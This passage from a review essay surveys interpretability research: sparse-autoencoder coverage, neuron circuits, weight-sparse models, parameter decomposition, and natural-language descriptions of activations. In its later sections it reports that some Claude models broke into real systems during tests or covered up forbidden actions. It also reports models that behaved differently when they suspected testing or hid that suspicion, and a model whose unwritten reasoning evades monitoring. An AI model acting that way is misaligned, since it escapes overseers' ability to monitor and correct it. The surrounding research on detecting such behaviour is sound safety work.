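Suppose the model's score for "are" normally exceeds its score for "is" by 4.0. The difference falls to 0 when every unit is set to its average, and is 3.8 when only the chosen units are active. The circuit then preserves 95 percent of the behaviour. The team also tested the reverse by setting only the chosen units to their averages, which should remove the preference for "are".

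Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating contributions, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly. That is roughly the size of circuits made of SAE latents from dictionaries eight times as wide as the activation (about 32,000 latents per layer). Tests on Gemma 2 supported the same conclusion.

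The team also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including ones for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. Anthropic had used a dictionary to find the same six categories in a different model. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

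For common behaviours like these, a researcher may not need to train a dictionary. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing new dictionary methods with neurons, which recent work on circuits had not done. Interpreting neurons still takes work, though. The neuron descriptions came from a separate project that generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept the best, and Arora and colleagues say their fuller circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

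The result is less informative about rare concepts. Subject–verb agreement comes up in nearly every sentence, and the study didn't test whether a much wider dictionary would beat neurons on something obscure. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. When explaining one output, a researcher can often tell from the prompt which meaning applies, but someone reading through a list of neurons has no prompt to go by. A list of all the neurons covers everything the MLPs compute, but it isn't a list of concepts that anyone could check for dangerous ones.

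### What a missing rare concept defeats

The three uses depend on coverage to different degrees. Suppose that each relevant concept has the same chance of having a latent, independently of the others. An investigator looking for a lead needs a latent for at least one of ten relevant concepts. Someone explaining an output needs latents for all three concepts behind it, and a safety auditor needs latents for all ten dangerous concepts in the model.

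| Chance that a concept has a latent | At least one of ten | All three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 97% | 90% |

The numbers of concepts are invented, and real gaps aren't independent, because a dictionary that lacks one rare concept probably lacks other equally rare ones. But the order of the columns doesn't depend on these details. A dictionary with poor coverage can still be a good source of leads, while one with 99 percent coverage would miss at least one of the ten dangerous concepts about a tenth of the time.

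A concept missing from the dictionary weakens the explanation of an output only if the concept was active on that output. Researchers may then be able to detect the gap by treating the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct as a separate unit. Arora and colleagues included this reconstruction error in the SAE circuits they tested whenever its estimated contribution was large enough. If the contribution is large, the explanation is incomplete, and researchers can turn to neurons or train a specialised dictionary on similar text.

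An auditor who wants to certify that nothing dangerous is present gets no such warning, because a concept that doesn't occur in the test text adds no error and a very rare one barely changes the average. The auditor would need another way to count the concepts missing from the dictionary, which is possible only with artificial data, where researchers know the true features. In such a test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The share could be quite different in a language model, but nobody can currently measure it there.

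Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, that latent may miss some instances of it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond at all to the French phrase. An auditor who relied on that latent would miss mentions of a living room in French text. A wider dictionary wouldn't obviously fix this, and might make it worse if it divided concepts by language or context.

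If someone can name a danger, a linear probe can detect it with less compute than a dictionary and, on the evidence so far, more reliably. The strongest reason to build a dictionary with a billion latents is therefore to find rare dangers that nobody has thought to name, but none of these tests measures how well a dictionary of any width does that.

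## How laboratories revised their interpretability plans

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all shifted effort away from ever wider dictionaries. The shift followed Anthropic's warning about the compute required and OpenAI's remark about "billions or trillions of features", but the researchers mostly gave other reasons for it. Compute was the main reason only for Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic responded by looking for algorithms that use less of it.

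| Change of plan | Who and when | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Make dictionary training more efficient | Anthropic, 2024 | Cost |
| Do less research on SAEs | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Poor results on tasks |
| Split up a model's weights instead of its activations | Apollo Research, 2025 | Reconstruction error, and the wish to describe the computation itself |
| Train models with few connections | OpenAI, November 2025 | Tangled connections in ordinary models |
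| Choose research by its measurable use | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Slow progress towards full understanding |
| Describe activations in words | Anthropic, May 2026 | Explanations that people can read directly |
| Study neurons directly | Goodfire and Anthropic fellows, late 2026 | Neurons seem easier to interpret than researchers had thought |
| Put near-term safety work first | Anthropic, December 2026 | The needs of current safety work |

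### Anthropic's search for cheaper dictionaries

Anthropic (2024) published its scaling laws for dictionaries in April 2024 and gave the amount of compute that SAEs need on large models as the reason for the study. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding a complete set of features would take more compute than training the model itself, but they still wanted to continue the work. The loss of their SAEs fell predictably with compute, so a more efficient algorithm would probably help.

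An early objection was that SAEs described the model badly, whatever they cost to train. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at one layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once. If each SAE reduced the equivalent training compute tenfold and the increases in loss simply added up, SAEs at three layers would reduce it roughly a thousandfold.

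Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's GPT-4 study, basically agreed, but added that reconstruction isn't all that matters. He proposed a second measure, whether people can explain exactly when a latent activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought Bushnaq was probably right about the damage, but found the conversion into compute hard to do well. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

Anthropic kept working on the method and published further techniques for training dictionaries in January 2025. Two months later, it traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million latents that spanned all the model's layers. By June 2026, Anthropic described SAEs as "a valuable tool" for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model did something concerning, look for important active latents, and use them to monitor other transcripts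 or to trace what caused the behaviour.

According to the June update, an SAE gives a separate set of active latents for each token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret. Many of the latents are also "boring", because they concern syntax or particular word choices. These practical problems have little to do with missing latents. A wider dictionary would not reduce the number of activations, since the number of active latents per token is k, not the dictionary width n.

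Kevin Der and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. For a 500-token answer, an ordinary SAE with 100 active latents per token gives 50,000 entries to read, while an averaged one with 100 active latents gives 100. They compared the two kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one example, the model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

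A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74 percent of the time using the averaged latents, compared with 95 percent using ordinary latents, which often respond to specific phrases. The averaged latents summarize the turn better but capture less detail, so they are poorly suited to finding a rare concept that appears in a single word.

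### Google DeepMind's turn to useful tasks

The clearest break with SAEs came in March 2025, after they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues cited this result and parallel work when they announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". They also stressed that the probes worked well and took little compute. Their stated reason was the SAEs' performance on a task, not the number of latents in a complete dictionary or the cost of training one.

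Google DeepMind cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders but continued to train them, and it released a new set, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

That same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. A team first picks a problem it is well placed to work on, then measures its progress on a proxy task, a smaller, testable stand-in for the problem. It chooses a method last, and that method may not involve interpretability.

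Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that represented this suspicion, suppressed them, and repeated the tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more. The researchers needed a few directions for one concept they could name, so the result didn't depend on how many other concepts a dictionary covered.

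Nanda's doubts about full understanding go beyond SAEs. The podcast host Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Wiblin attributed this to technical and practical barriers. The team said it based its decision in March on the probing results, though a dictionary of a trillion latents would certainly be a practical barrier.

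One objection to the pragmatic approach is that nobody can identify the most important discoveries in advance by their usefulness. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, even after developing them. A field that funded only plans expected to work within ten years would not have funded their work.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability and black-box methods by the same task scores, even though interpretability methods carry a large overhead that black-box methods avoid. The work that survives is then whatever beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced understanding. The essay argues that researchers should commit to either task scores or understanding as their standard, since if they try to use both, "the metric one eats the other".

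Google DeepMind asks researchers who share its goals to do more pragmatic work "on the margin", which leaves room for others to pursue understanding for its own sake. Before 2025 the field already relied on a score, reconstruction error, which turned out to predict usefulness poorly, so dropping task scores wouldn't by itself bring back understanding as the measure.

Still, Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list so that they could find dangers nobody had thought of, and it is hard to design a proxy task for that.

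### Training models with few connections

OpenAI instead responded to the difficulty of interpreting ordinary models by changing the models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

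A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, so even someone who knows what it responds to can't easily follow what it does. If each neuron had only a handful of connections, a person could trace them all.

To test this, the team wrote simple tasks and removed parts of each model until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task remained. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

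1. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other whether it is single or double.
2. A later attention step, which moves information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the second signal to the current position, and the model predicts the matching mark.

At a similar pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense ones. Larger sparse models also offered a better combination of ability and interpretability. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability.

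Given that multiplier, saving compute can't be a reason for the switch. If it held for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the sparse equivalent would take 10^28 to 10^29, at least about as much as the highest estimate for a billion latents at each of 100 layers. This extrapolation from tiny models is crude, and a better training method could change the result.

One objection is that nobody will deploy a model that costs a hundred times more, and that understanding a small sparse model doesn't explain the dense one people use. In response, the team trained a sparse model together with an existing dense model, along with learned maps that translate between their activations at each layer. A researcher can then change a concept in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense one. The team presented these results as preliminary.

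Gao defended the broader goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), published within days of Google DeepMind's post. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Seeing the whole state matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model is either honest or hiding its aims. He also argued that future systems will differ from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

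He also thought researchers could measure the ambitious programme's progress by checking how small a circuit is and how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. This partly answers the worry that work without a practical task has no feedback, but not the worry about how long the work will take. Finding circuits for matching quotation marks is still far from explaining a frontier model's decision to deceive someone, and Google DeepMind's case rests largely on how much work remains.

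### Splitting up the weights

Another group wanted to decompose the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes, instead of its activations. Bushnaq, who had complained about the damage SAEs do, was one of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, lists high reconstruction errors and the expense of applying the method to large models among the problems with dictionary learning. It also argues that a dictionary describes what is present in an activation but not how the model uses it.

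Parameter decomposition represents a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any given input. For example, a tiny network might double its first input number and triple its second. Its weight matrix has a 2 and a 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can be split into one matrix with only the 2 and another with only the 3, so that each component corresponds to one thing the network does. On the input (5, 0), removing the second component doesn't change the output.

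In a real network, the components aren't known in advance, so a training procedure has to find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and can reproduce the network's output on each input when only a few are switched on. The method needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical. The newer version uses much smaller pieces, predicts which of them matter for an input, and randomly weakens the others during training to check that they don't matter.

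Because the components have to add up to the original weights, the method leaves no unexplained remainder of the kind that SAEs have, if training succeeds. Both papers tested it on toy networks for which the researchers already knew the right answer. This is sensible for a new method, but it provides no scaling curve to compare with those for SAEs.

It is also unclear whether the approach needs fewer parts. The number of weights limits how many independent components they can contain, but that limit is high. A model with 100 billion weights has room for a billion components of 100 weights each.

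Work at Anthropic suggests that reading the weights would be hard even with a perfect dictionary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the hope of reading a network like a computer program. Given a dictionary, researchers can calculate how strongly each latent directly affects each later one. These virtual weights should describe the model's computation in every context. But the latents share far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so the calculation also gives connections that the model doesn't use or that slightly harm it.

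In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights linked latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure such interference, and scored each connection by the size of its effect on the output and by whether it helped. The original plan required not only a complete dictionary but also a way to tell real connections from interference. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the dictionary's width, so two layers with a billion latents each would have 10^18.

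### Describing activations in words

The method that has been applied to the most capable models does not use latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry as much information about the activation as possible.

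The pair resembles an SAE, but with a sentence in place of the list of active latents. To represent a particular San Francisco coffee shop, an SAE needs a latent for it or a combination of latents that happens to identify it. A language model can name the shop with words it already has, so researchers don't have to choose a width in advance.

The team applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation where the model could infer it from context. This is evidence that training works at the scale of a frontier model, which no one has shown for parameter decomposition or weight-sparse training, but it isn't a scaling law. Gender and occupation are also common concepts, so these results don't show how well the method works on a concept that occurs once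 in a billion tokens.

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could read the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is closer to discovering unnamed problems than the probing and steering tests were.

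The main objection is that the descriptions may be wrong. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth or readability. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the first copy can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that no one can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. With an SAE, at least, the score of each latent is a fixed calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded by checking their case studies against other methods, such as changing the prompt. That works for investigating one incident, where a false lead wastes some time, but it would be a weak basis for certifying that a model has no dangerous concept.

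Writing the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, a 100-token description of one activation takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, compared with about 1.6 × 10^13 to score the same activation with a billion-latent SAE. Because the descriptions are free text, the method gives up enumeration altogether. The published reason for using it is that people can read the explanations directly, not that dictionaries have to be too wide.

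The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads an activation with a single linear map per layer. It measures how small changes in an activation affect what comes later in the model, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the result to show which concepts the activation represents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. Some positions give very noisy measurements, so they grouped similar activations, fitted a separate map to each group, and learned how much weight to give each map, which mostly meant discarding the bad ones. The improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For activations of 8,192 numbers, a map between two activations has 67 million entries, while a billion-latent SAE has 16 trillion weights.

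### The return to neurons

All of these plans assume that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study. By late 2026, some researchers doubted this. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread that evidence.

In the best-known example, a feature for cars in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to be spread across unrelated neurons that respond to dogs. Cammarata now finds that no later part of the network uses that combination to represent a car. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same. He got similar results across a 300-fold range of network sizes.

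His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated study he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. When a neuron still seems to have several jobs, he thinks it usually started with one and expanded into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

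If he is right, the model determines the number of units to interpret. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, close to the number of GPT-2 latents that EleutherAI estimated it could label for less than $10,000.

But this wouldn't give every rare concept its own unit. In Cammarata's account, a network with little room uses one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. An obscure car would still lack its own neuron. He acknowledges that his percentages also depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one job. The disagreement over superposition is still open, since Turner and colleagues at Anthropic were treating neurons as mixtures of several features as recently as August 2026.

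In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the texts that activate each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

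Neurons are appealing partly because they are convenient, requiring neither a dictionary nor labels. But Shone and Dunlap also report, from a companion study, that models store facts across many neurons. A person may be able to interpret how a fact is stored even if no single neuron represents it.

The idea has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This doesn't show that OpenAI had chosen neurons over sparse models or dictionaries.

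### Anthropic's priorities at the end of 2026

Anthropic had been the laboratory most committed to understanding models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus until recently was a long-term effort to decompose networks into interpretable components and work out how those components interact. Over the past year, the team moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

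Lindsey's first reason is that safety teams need help understanding misaligned behaviour, catching it during training and use, and predicting how training will shape a model. Several Claude models had broken into real systems during tests or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. He also reports that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts, which makes it important to study how such training generalizes.

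He is also concerned that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in activations, people will have to interpret the activations to monitor it.

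This position is close to the one Google DeepMind had reached a year earlier, but Anthropic came to it for different reasons. Google DeepMind started from a disappointing test of SAEs, while Lindsey starts from what current models do and what safety teams need from interpretability. The objection about Newton and Darwin applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because 18 months is a short time for basic science. Lindsey would presumably answer that the incidents have already happened.

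None of these demands requires a complete dictionary. A few million good latents may be enough to monitor for a known kind of misalignment or explain one incident, and so may a probe, a written description or a set of neurons.
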